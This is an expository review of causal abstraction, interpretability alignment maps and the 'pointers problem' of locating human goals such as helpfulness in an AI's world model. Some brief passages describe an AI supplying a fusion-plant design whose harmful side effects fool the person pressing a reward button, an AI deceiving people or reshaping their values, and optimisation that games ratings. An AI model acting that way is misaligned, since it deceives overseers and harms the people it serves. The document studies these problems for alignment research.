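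The other condition concerns interventions that add to earlier ones. Suppose the patient's LDL would stay at 120 without intervention. A doctor fixes HDL at 50, so the total is 170. The doctor then also fixes LDL at 100. In the detailed model, the second step adds to the first. If the coarse model describes the steps as "set the total to 170" and "set the total to 150", the second contradicts the first. Rubenstein and colleagues rule out intervention maps like this one because people who used the coarse model to plan a series of steps would make mistakes.

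They also prove that averages can work as causal variables. When many low-level causes affect many low-level outcomes linearly, the average cause has a definite effect on the average outcome if a unit of each cause adds the same total amount to the outcomes. LDL and HDL fail this condition because a unit of LDL adds 2 to the risk and a unit of HDL subtracts 1. Accuracy and clarity would meet it if users rewarded a unit of each equally, and it would then not matter how the company raised helpfulness.

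Even this theorem holds only for interventions that set all the causes, all the outcomes, or both. A doctor who sets only LDL has not set the total to a particular value, because the total still depends on HDL. Rubenstein and colleagues stress that none of their examples would be exact if they allowed more interventions.

### Stricter definitions

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that exact transformation is too permissive, and tighten the definition in several steps.

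Beckers and Halpern first object that two models can match largely because of the probabilities chosen for them. Suppose two unrelated models are each certain to be in one particular state, and the only intervention allowed is doing nothing. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other. They therefore require the match to hold whatever the probabilities of the background conditions in the detailed model, and call this a uniform transformation.

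A separately chosen intervention map can also hide important differences between models. In one of their examples, X1 determines X2 in the first model, while the two variables are unrelated in the second. The first model permits only interventions that set X1, and the second permits only interventions that give both variables the same value. The results always match, so each model counts as a uniform transformation of the other, although they disagree about whether X1 causes X2. The company could have the same problem if every change in training that it tried raised helpfulness and ratings together. A model in which helpfulness causes ratings would then match the results as well as one in which the training affects each separately.

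To prevent this, Beckers and Halpern derive the intervention map from the state map. An intervention on LDL and HDL counts as "set the total to 180" only if the detailed states it leaves possible correspond exactly to the coarse states with a total of 180. They also require every coarse state to have a detailed counterpart. A coarse model that meets these conditions is a τ-abstraction, where τ (tau) is the state map.

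A strong abstraction must permit every intervention the state map allows, and these must cover every intervention on the coarse variables. Total cholesterol fails this test because it would have to work for every combination of LDL and HDL. But the test can also exclude useful models. Beckers and Halpern describe an object with a mass, a velocity and a height, which a coarse model summarises as kinetic and potential energy. Setting only the mass leaves every combination of energies possible, so the derived map translates it as "do nothing", although changing the mass of a moving object changes its energy. The coarse model isn't a strong abstraction, but it works well if we permit only interventions that set mass, velocity and height together.

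Beckers and Halpern expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful version. It is a strong abstraction that sorts the low-level variables into separate groups and computes one high-level variable from each, with an optional group of leftovers that the high-level model omits. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) explains that the grouping matters because exactness guarantees that two models agree about interventions but doesn't establish which low-level variables correspond to which high-level one. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) gives a more general definition that covers many of these notions.

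### Measuring how far an abstraction is wrong

Few useful high-level models are exact. In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) point out that the ideal gas law is inaccurate for real gases but extremely useful. Their main example is El Niño, a climate pattern in the Pacific. The detailed model contains wind speeds and sea surface temperatures at many locations, and wind affects temperature. Earlier researchers looked for one summary of the winds and one of the temperatures, such that a given change in the wind summary would have the same effect on the temperature summary whichever individual winds changed. They found a pair that worked approximately, and one value of the temperature summary matched what climate scientists call El Niño.

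An approximate abstraction needs a measure of error. For a single intervention, the error is the gap between the coarse model's prediction and the summary of what happens in the detailed model. We can then use the largest error over all permitted interventions as the error of the whole abstraction.

If a diet may raise LDL, HDL or any mixture of the two, raising total cholesterol by 10 can change the risk by anything from −10 to 20. The single prediction with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, 5, or 0.5 per unit of total cholesterol. It is 15 too low for a diet that raises only LDL and 15 too high for one that raises only HDL. The table shows how the result depends on which diets are permitted.

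| Permitted ways to raise the total by 10 | Effect on risk | Best single prediction | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the rise through LDL | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| 70% to 90% through LDL | 11 to 17 | 14 | 3 |
| Any mixture of increases | −10 to 20 | 5 | 15 |
| One kind may fall while the other rises more | No limit | None | No limit |

In the last row, for example, a diet could raise LDL by 30 and lower HDL by 20. The total would rise by only 10, but the risk would rise by 80.

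We could also average the error over all interventions, which makes it depend on how common each intervention is. Suppose 90% of diets work entirely through LDL and 10% entirely through HDL, and the average effect on risk is 17. Predicting 17 for every diet gives an average error of 5.4, but for a patient on one of the HDL diets the prediction is off by 27 and has the wrong sign.

### Testing abstractions on simulated systems

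In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared more than thirty ways of scoring high-level explanations. They built ten simulated systems whose correct explanations are known, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, a gene network and an old computer processor. For each system, they deliberately broke the explanation and checked whether the scores distinguished the correct version from the broken one.

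Scores based on matching observed behaviour, on input-output sensitivity or on shared information were unreliable. Scores based on causal abstraction did best, particularly the causal abstraction error, which Méloux and colleagues introduce. It samples interventions at random, carries out each one in both models and averages the gap between the results. It also disturbs the low-level variables that the explanation leaves out, which should make no difference if they are irrelevant.

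In six further experiments, each with a subtle flaw in the explanation, the scores detected all six flaws only when they included this last check. Without it, they missed two. The company could apply the same check to an account in which only helpfulness affects ratings. That account leaves out polish, so the company could vary the polish of answers while keeping their substance fixed and see whether ratings change.

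Causal scores succeeded partly because of how the benchmark was designed. Méloux and colleagues chose systems that have a clean causal abstraction, and they made the six flaws either invisible in ordinary observation or visible only under particular interventions. The results are good evidence that observational scores can miss such flaws, but they are not evidence of how often real explanations have them. Every high-level model in the benchmark was also deterministic, unlike most models of human goals.

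For most of the systems, about 30 random interventions were enough to expose a broken explanation. But the number needed depends on how often the explanation fails. In one experiment, a small network ranked the items in a list, and the broken explanation was wrong only when the first item was the smallest. This happens less often in longer lists, so the number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length. If an explanation fails for 1% of interventions, about 300 random ones give a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

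### Why a search can break a goal that worked before

The importance of the permitted interventions suggests that a goal variable can be sound for familiar actions but fail when an optimiser's search reaches unfamiliar ones. None of these papers tests this inference.

In the example where users reward clarity and don't notice accuracy, suppose all the company's past changes in training raised accuracy and clarity by equal amounts. Each extra unit of helpfulness then came with 1 extra point in ratings, so b = 1 described every change correctly. The company now runs an automated search that keeps whatever raises ratings most. It finds a change that raises clarity by 3 and lowers accuracy by 3. Helpfulness, as the company defines it, stays the same, while ratings rise by 6.

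The old model predicts no indirect effect, so the company attributes all 6 points to the direct effect, as if the new version were flattering its users. The points actually came from clarity, which is part of helpfulness. The model also doesn't reveal the loss of accuracy, because the gain in clarity offsets it in the total.

Random tests might not have revealed the problem if very few possible changes trade accuracy for clarity. But a search for high ratings favours the changes with the largest effect on ratings per unit of helpfulness, which are the ones the old model gets most wrong. This is a form of extremal Goodhart, in which selection reaches values where an earlier relationship no longer holds. The relationship fails here because the search changes the mixture of components, which can happen even if the total score stays within its usual range.

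The company could retest its model on the changes the search proposes, or it could track accuracy and clarity separately. Rubenstein and colleagues recommend the second approach for cholesterol, where they think researchers have to consider LDL and HDL individually. But accuracy is also a macro-variable. It might combine correct facts with sound reasoning, and users may respond to these differently. Splitting the goal helps only if the different ways of raising each part have sufficiently similar effects.

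### Whether everyday variables can meet the standard

Many quantities that people usually treat as causes would fail an exact test. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Garrido Mejia, 2022) gives several examples of variables for which it is unclear what an intervention would be.

- Today's temperature might mean the temperature of the air around a sensor or the average for the region. The two normally agree, but heating only the air around the sensor would separate them. Only the regional average has much effect on tomorrow's weather.
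- The hours a person spends on work, exercise, sleep and everything else add up to 24. An extra hour of exercise has to come from something else, so we can't isolate its effect on health from the effect of, say, sleeping less.
- Many policies would raise a country's gross national product, and it is hard to say which of them count as interventions on the product itself.

They also identify a circularity. An action is an intervention on a variable if it affects other things only through that variable, but we already need a causal model to know whether it does. The company wants to find out whether its new training affects ratings only through helpfulness, but it would have to know this already to call the training an intervention on helpfulness.

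Janzing and Garrido Mejia suggest starting from actions instead. We first choose a set of actions to treat as elementary, then define the causal structure so that each changes only one mechanism. They compare this with the simpler solution of discussing only the effects of controls that people can operate. The company would then estimate the total effect of its training on ratings and stop trying to explain the role of helpfulness. They accept that this avoids the conceptual problems, but object that it abandons any causal understanding of what happens between the controls and their effects.

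Their approach suits goals such as helpfulness, which are part of how people understand the world but don't correspond to an obvious part of an answer. Its drawback is that two people who choose different elementary actions may arrive at different causal structures. It also doesn't solve the cholesterol problem. If the company declares that correcting a fact and rewording a paragraph are both elementary ways to raise helpfulness, it still has to find out whether they have the same effect on ratings.

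Others would keep the consistency requirement but relax it. Rubenstein and colleagues suggest that a slightly inaccurate model with few variables may be preferable to an accurate but complicated one. How much inaccuracy is acceptable depends on the decision. An error of 3 in a predicted effect of 14 would rarely change a doctor's advice, but an error of 15 in a predicted effect of 5 could easily change it.

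### One treatment with many versions

VanderWeele has proposed a more permissive reading of composite measures, in which each score is a treatment with many versions. For example, a total cholesterol of 180 is one treatment, and each combination of LDL and HDL that adds up to 180 is a version of it. An estimated effect of the total is then an average over the versions that occur in the study population. On this reading, a study of a composite score can be informative even if no single variable underlies the score.

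The average has a clear meaning, but only for a particular mixture of versions. Suppose that LDL accounts for 80% of any rise in total cholesterol in one population and only 20% in another. A rise of 10 then increases the risk by 14 in the first population and reduces it by 4 in the second. Two flawless studies, one in each population, would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether total cholesterol is harmful, and each would be correct for its own population.

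Spirtes and Scheines are less willing to accept a single number. If the researcher doesn't know how a manipulation will change the components, they think the most informative answer is the whole range of possible effects, though "can't tell" is also reasonable. They consider it misleading to report one value without warning that making the same change another way could have a completely different result. As a compromise, they allow assigning probabilities to the underlying components and averaging over them.

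The choice between these positions depends on what the estimate is for. An average over the improvements in helpfulness that a company actually made is a reasonable way to describe how much they contributed to ratings. That average reliably predicts the effect of the company's next change only if the change has a similar mixture of accuracy and clarity to the earlier ones.

### Does causal abstraction become trivial?

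So far we have used a simple state map that adds LDL to HDL. If we may choose any map, we can make almost anything look consistent. For example, we could define a new variable as 2 × LDL − HDL. Its effect on risk is exactly 1 per unit for every possible diet, but only because we built the formula for risk into its definition. A company that defined helpfulness as "whatever raises ratings" would also have a perfectly consistent variable, and would find that every change in ratings was mediated by helpfulness.

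Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general result of this kind for neural networks. To test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm, researchers often look for an invertible function, called an alignment map, that re-describes the activity in one layer as a new set of variables. One or more of these should play the role of a variable in the algorithm. The researchers then copy the values of the matching variables from a run on one input into a run on another, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

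The theorem states that if the alignment map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task passes this test on every network, given five assumptions:

- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text
- different inputs always produce different activity in every layer
- in every layer, some pattern of activity produces each possible output
- the network is large enough, and has its layers in a suitable order, to fit the algorithm
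- the network solves the task

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If the activity in a layer identifies the input, a sufficiently complicated map can compute from it what the algorithm would do. The third assumption guarantees that some activity produces the required output. The map then contains the algorithm, regardless of what the network computes.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then break off after "Kristi gave it to", where the correct continuation is "Juana". With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm they tested matched language models perfectly under intervention, even untrained models with random weights. With only linear maps, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

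Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but draw a milder conclusion. They grant that a network implements every such algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map gives precise control over the network's behaviour. But they don't think every implemented algorithm explains the behaviour well, because a good explanation should also help us predict what the system will do in new situations.

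They illustrate this with a child who sees two shapes and two faces and must say whether the shapes match each other in the same way as the faces do. One explanation of the child's success is that the child judges each pair separately and then compares the two judgements. If so, a child who can tell up from down should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong or too broad, however well it fitted the original answers.

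Sutter and colleagues' own results support the emphasis on new cases. When they trained an alignment map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it failed. Their theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. Still, some of their complicated maps generalised to new sentences when the names were familiar, so success on held-out examples is more convincing the more those examples differ from the training examples.

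Another response is to restrict the maps, for instance to linear ones. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that this isn't enough. They describe a language model in which one direction of activity records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, while a separate direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two directions into a single variable. Copying this variable from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then changes "is" to "are", so the model appears to use gender to choose the verb when it doesn't. They found such false variables in trained models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

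Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their causal abstraction error has a related weakness, because it scores a supplied map and can't by itself rule out one contrived to pass. Grouping variables into separate clusters and disturbing the variables left over make contrived maps harder to find, but not impossible. The company can further protect itself by settling its definition of helpfulness before looking at the ratings, then testing that definition on training changes different from those used to develop it. If the company adjusts the weights on accuracy and clarity until the direct effect disappears, the result shows only that some choice of weights can remove the effect.

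## Finding a person's goal in a machine's model of the world

A company can settle its definition of helpfulness in advance only if it can describe helpfulness using things it can identify in an answer. People often can't do this for the goals they care about. They think about happiness or trust using concepts from their own model of the world, and an AI's model may be very different. To pursue such a goal, the AI needs something in its model that corresponds to the person's concept.

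*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) argued that finding a person's goal in a machine's model of the world was the main conceptual obstacle to building AI that does what people want. Earlier sections mostly treated G as a quantity that exists but is missing from the data. Here we also have to ask what G refers to outside the mind of the person who wants it.

### Caring about things one can only infer

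Suppose an AI tries to learn a person's values by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that the pictures barely cover. The person doesn't notice and ranks that world as high as a similar one without the genocide. If another world's pictures include a news report about mass graves, the person ranks it low. The AI may conclude that people want genocides to stay out of the news.

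The AI has learned what affects the person's estimate of how good a world is, but the person cares about the world itself. To explain why this is hard to fix, Wentworth models the person as somebody who has a causal model of the world, assigns probabilities to what they can't see, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The argument has three steps:

1. Most variables in the person's model are latent. Light reaches the person's eyes, and they infer trees, cars and other people's moods from it.
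2. The person's utility depends on the true values of these latent variables, not on estimates of them. Someone whose friend disappeared ten years ago may want the friend to be living happily, even if they will never find out.
3. The latent variables are defined within the person's model. Nothing guarantees that the world, or anybody else's model of it, contains a matching variable.

Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, an AI can't satisfy this wish. It could persuade the person that ghosts are happy, but the person wants more than that belief.

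The pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and to explain what "correspond" means. It gets its name because our concepts feel to us like pointers to real things, and some of them probably are. For example, trees share a pattern that occurs in many places, and examining one tree tells us about others, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could discover the pattern.

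An AI meant to help a person will therefore make poor predictions if it uses the person's model, because it inherits the person's mistakes. But a better model may not include the variables that the person cares about.

Asking the person to rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures doesn't avoid the dilemma. The person would have to predict the consequences of each action, and some actions might not fit into their model of the world. Someone from a premodern society, for example, might have no concepts with which to judge genetic engineering.

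Watching what people do isn't enough either, because their choices depend only on their estimates. Let u be a person's utility, which depends on latent variables, and define

v(observations, actions) = expected value of u, given those observations and actions

A person who maximised v would make the same choices as one who maximised u, even though v depends only on observations and actions. We also can't learn from a person's choices how much they value the happiness of people whom those choices can't affect.

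### Objections and variations

Some readers thought that a capable AI would avoid the problem because it would understand what people mean. Wentworth replied that understanding is not enough. Suppose a developer trains an AI to maximise how often the developer presses a button, and promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion power plant. The AI may know exactly what the developer wants and still supply a design whose harmful side effects the developer won't notice until after pressing the button. The developer still has to connect the training signal to the right concept. One of the readers answered that this is a problem of motivating the AI, which they preferred to keep separate from the problem of finding the matching concept.

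In a review of the post, Kosoy considers the question important but not very new. It resembles what De Blanc called an ontological crisis, in which an agent changes its model of the world and has to work out what its old goals mean in the new one. Kosoy adds that people have many hypotheses rather than a single fixed model, and learn which are right, so their utility has to make sense under all of them. Kosoy suggests mapping each hypothesis into a simpler, shared description of the world and defining utility on that description. This would let a person care about hidden things without already having the correct model. But anything the shared description leaves out can't matter to the person, so somebody still has to choose the description well.

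Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, separates five related problems:

- People can't evaluate options well enough for an AI simply to optimise their evaluations, and it is unclear what a better evaluation by the same person would be.
- Nobody can write down all human values, so developers need a small amount of information that directs an AI to learn the rest.
- Many different sets of values fit the same behaviour, even if we prefer simple explanations.
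- An AI's model may not contain the variables that people's values refer to.
- An AI that is told to satisfy human values might change those values to make them easier to satisfy.

Demski thinks Wentworth's post is mainly about the fourth problem, and illustrates it with depression. People talk about depression as one hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of problems that reinforce each other. Suppose people could think of it only as a single condition, while an AI modeled the separate problems in detail but had no variable for depression. The AI could probably treat the problems better than people could, but nothing in its model would match the request to cure depression.

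Demski's answer is to judge the AI from the point of view of the person it is helping. The person needs good reason to believe that the AI's estimates track the truth about depression, much as a patient may trust an outstanding psychiatrist's judgement above their own. The AI doesn't need to have the person's concept, but its estimates have to agree with the true state rather than with the person's estimate of it, which the AI could match by deceiving them. This is a sensible target, but it depends on people trusting the right systems. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, training a model made people approve of its answers more, with little gain in correctness.

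Some readers saw no difficulty in the ghost example, since an AI can ignore ghosts that don't exist, so Demski makes the ghosts more important. Suppose people are honest, work hard and don't murder relatives because they want to please the ghosts of their ancestors. If they learned that there are no ghosts, they might keep all these values and drop the explanation. They might keep only the values that didn't depend on ghosts, such as physical pleasure and beauty. Or they might try to work out which values they would have held anyway. Demski argues that an AI shouldn't treat their immediate reaction as decisive, because they might not trust it themselves and might want help thinking it through.

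### Natural latents

The example of trees suggests that some concepts would appear in any good model of the world. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which this must happen. Suppose a person and an AI make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X1 and X2, but explain them with different latent variables. A latent variable Λ (lambda) is natural if it meets two requirements:

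- Mediation: X1 and X2 are independent given Λ. In symbols, P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) P(X2 | Λ). "Mediation" here is a statement about probabilities and doesn't require Λ to lie on a causal path.
- Redundancy: either part alone is enough to recover Λ, so that Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) for some functions f1 and f2.

For example, suppose two cameras photograph the same street at the same moment. Each photograph shows whether the street is wet, and nothing else in one photograph helps to predict the other. Whether the street is wet is then a natural latent. Instead of a variable for this, the AI might use the amount of recent rain and the route of the street-cleaning lorry. But its variables have to explain why the photographs always agree on whether the street is wet, so together they must determine whether it is.

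The theorem generalises this. If the person's latent variable is natural, it is a function of any latent variables the AI might use that also make X1 and X2 independent. This is because any information X1 and X2 share has to pass through the AI's variables, and redundancy means the person's variable consists entirely of shared information.

Conversely, among latent variables that satisfy mediation, only natural ones come with this guarantee. The AI could use the first photograph as its latent variable, because once we know that photograph, it has no remaining variation that could be related to the second. The person's variable would then be a function of the AI's only if it could be recovered from the first photograph. The AI could also use the second photograph, so the guarantee requires that the person's variable be recoverable from each photograph alone.

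Suppose the person cares about how many millimetres of rain fell, and this amount determines whether the street is wet. The amount satisfies mediation, but neither photograph reveals it exactly. An AI with a single variable for wet or dry would predict the photographs perfectly without containing any record of the amount.

In practice the conditions hold only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about the toss of a fair coin. In one of their examples, somebody flips a coin in two batches of 1,000. The coin's bias is unknown, and every value is equally likely beforehand. The more common side is nearly always the same in both batches, so seeing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about which side was more common in the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias would leave an average uncertainty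 about that side of at most roughly 0.12 bits. This bound is twice the redundancy error (0.058 bits) plus the mediation error (zero here).

### Which goals pass

Helpfulness fails the redundancy condition if we have only two noisy judgements of each answer. Suppose half of all answers solve the user's problem, and two experts each judge correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. One verdict reduces the uncertainty about whether an answer succeeded from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. Doubling this gives a guarantee of 0.94 bits, which is so close to the original 1 bit that it guarantees almost nothing.

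With two panels of nine such experts, each panel's verdicts leave less than 0.005 bits of uncertainty, and the guarantee improves to about 0.01 bits. Wentworth and Lorell similarly recommend combining many observations into a few large groups. If an AI modelled the panels' verdicts well, its latent variables would then almost certainly encode which answers succeeded.

But this works only if the experts' mistakes are unrelated. If all the experts favour polished answers, the panels' verdicts will be correlated even after conditioning on success. The natural latent is then closer to the experts' general impression, and an AI could predict the verdicts perfectly without representing success separately.

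Goals that leave few traces are even less likely to pass. In later comments on the post, Wentworth mentions paying somebody to engrave our names on a plaque and send it out of the solar system. We would care whether our names were really on the plaque, but if somebody removed the plaque just before launch, we might never find out. No later data would reveal the answer, so redundancy fails. The missing friend's happiness fails in the same way. So natural latents help least with some of the goals that motivated the pointers problem.

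A reader of *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly account of this research, raised the related objection that concepts such as love and humour may depend on how human minds work, so an AI with a different kind of mind may not find them natural. The theorem doesn't settle this, because it applies only to concepts that meet its conditions.

A variable can also meet the conditions and still be unsuitable for causal analysis. If two laboratories accurately report a patient's total cholesterol and nothing else, the total is a natural latent over the two reports, but it is still ambiguous as a cause of heart disease. *The Plan* acknowledges such a gap. It describes natural latents as a starting point that may show which variables belong in high-level laws, but says little about the laws relating those variables.

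### When two models only nearly agree

The theorem assumes that the person and the AI make exactly the same predictions about X1 and X2. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024), an earlier post by the same researchers, shows how much can go wrong if they don't.

A hypothetical device receives a message of one million random bits and outputs another million, which are either a copy of the message or unrelated noise. Two observers disagree about which it outputs, and each thinks the chance that the other is right is about one in a million billion.

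For the first observer, the whole message is very nearly a natural latent, because it appears in both the input and the output. For the second, an empty variable is very nearly a natural latent, because the input and output have almost nothing in common. The two latents differ by a million bits, but the observers' predictions are only about 50 bits apart by a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, since 50 bits of evidence would convince either observer of the other's view.

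The researchers partly repaired the result by constructing the latents differently. In this example, the new latents still differ in how much information they contain, but the observers agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the message. They also proved a general bound for this construction, which weakens as the number of variables grows.

One reader questioned whether the original result was a flaw, because a short scientific paper can rightly change how researchers divide up a whole field. A small amount of evidence may therefore sometimes justify very different concepts. That seems right, but it makes translation harder. A person and an AI who have learned from different data could not assume that they share a concept just because their predictions are close.

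### Learned representations as measurements

Even if an AI's model contains the right information, somebody has to extract it in a form that supports causal conclusions. Causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning, tries to recover causal variables from raw data such as video. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) suggests treating the learned variables as measurements. Each one is a function of one or more true causal variables, just as an indicator depends on a construct.

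They call such a measurement causally valid for a calculation if using it in place of the true variable gives the same answer. A learned variable may therefore be valid for one calculation but not another.

Many methods guarantee only that a learned variable is an invertible function of the true one, so it keeps all the information but its scale is unknown. In the table's invented example, the learned score is the square root of true helpfulness.

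| True helpfulness | Learned score | Share of old answers | Share of new answers | Average rating of old answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 50% | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 80% | 0% | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | 10% | 50% | 5 |

Average helpfulness rises from 4.1 to 4.5 under the new training, but the average score falls from 1.9 to 1.5. A company that had only the score would get the direction of the average effect wrong. Even a linear rescaling changes the size of the effect, because Yao and colleagues show that multiplying a cause and its outcome by unknown constants multiplies the estimated effect by the ratio of those constants, which could be anything. Researchers need to know the scales of both variables to estimate an average effect.

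The unknown scale doesn't matter when we only need to hold a variable fixed. Yao and colleagues prove this for confounders. We adjust for a confounder by comparing cases that have the same value of it, and an invertible function of the confounder groups the cases in the same way.

The same reasoning applies to a mediator. If there is no confounding or measurement error, the company can find the indirect effect from the table by weighting the old answers' ratings by the new answers' shares. The average rating rises from 2.2 to 3.0, so the indirect effect is 0.8, whether we label the rows 0, 4 and 9 or 0, 2 and 3. The company could learn how much of the effect on ratings ran through helpfulness without knowing how much helpfulness had improved on average.

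But it could not assume that ratings change linearly with the score. Multiplying the slope of ratings on the score among old answers by the change in the average score would give about −0.4 instead of 0.8.

### The T-MEX score

A learned variable may also mix in things that it isn't supposed to measure. Yao and colleagues propose a check called the Test-based Measurement Exclusivity score, or T-MEX. It works as follows:

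1. The researcher states which true variables each learned variable should depend on.
2. For every pair of a true and a learned variable, a statistical test asks whether they are still related once all the other true variables are held fixed.
3. The score is the number of pairs for which the test result disagrees with the researcher's statement.

Zero is the best possible score, but a good representation may score slightly higher by chance. If the representation should be unrelated to two of the true variables and each test has a 5% false alarm rate, the expected score can be up to 0.1, even if the tests never miss a real relation.

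Yao and colleagues tested the score in a simulation with three hidden variables, Z1, Z2 and Z3. They wanted to estimate the effect of one observed variable on another. Z1 confounded that effect, so they needed a representation that measured Z1 alone. They compared three representations on 50 simulated data sets of 4,096 cases each. The last three columns show R², the share of each hidden variable's variance that the representation could predict.

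| Representation | T-MEX | Z1 | Z2 | Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Barely trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Fully trained, then mixed with some Z2 and Z3 | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

R² is a poor guide here because Z1 affects the other two variables. The fully trained representation predicts Z2 and Z3 well even though it measures only Z1. The deliberately mixed representation looks good because it still predicts 94% of the variance in Z1. The T-MEX score distinguished the three representations, and higher scores were associated with larger errors in the estimated effect.

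In another simulation, Yao and colleagues used a representation in which one learned variable mixed two true ones. A standard program still found the correct causal graph in 77% of cases, so a correct-looking graph is not good evidence that each variable measures the right thing.

They then used real data from a randomised experiment on whether exposure to a pathogen changed how often ants groomed each other. People had watched some of the 44 videos and recorded when grooming occurred, and the researchers trained 2,400 classifiers to recognise it in the rest. They kept only the classifiers that were more than 80% accurate and tested them directly for differential error, which occurs when a classifier's output depends on the exposure even though the true behaviour is the same.

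On average, classifiers that passed the test gave less biased estimates of the exposure's effect than those that failed (p = 0.0047). The p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the classifiers all learned from the same videos and were not independent. Still, the experiment illustrates why accuracy isn't enough, since equally accurate classifiers can differ in how much their mistakes depend on the exposure. Passing the test doesn't prove that a classifier's mistakes are independent of the exposure, because no valid test of this kind can detect every possible dependence.

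### Why the score needs the true goal

To calculate the score, researchers need cases with both the learned variable and the true one. The ant researchers could get these by watching videos. Nobody can do the same for a goal that has never been observed, so T-MEX can't by itself validate a measure of such a goal.

Using the best available measure in place of the truth may even reverse the result. Suppose the company treats its expert grades as true helpfulness and tests whether, among answers with the same grade, a learned measure depends on the training version. A measure that copied the grades would pass, no matter how much the experts favoured polish.

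A perfect measure of helpfulness could fail the test. In the earlier example with random grading errors, answers with a grade of 1 had an average helpfulness of 0.6 if they came from the old version and 1 if they came from the new one. A perfect measure would show this difference, which would count as evidence of bias under the test.

The company could apply the score properly to tasks with an answer key, if it defines helpfulness on those tasks as correctness. A measure that passed on those tasks might still respond to polish in requests for advice or comfort, which have no answer key.
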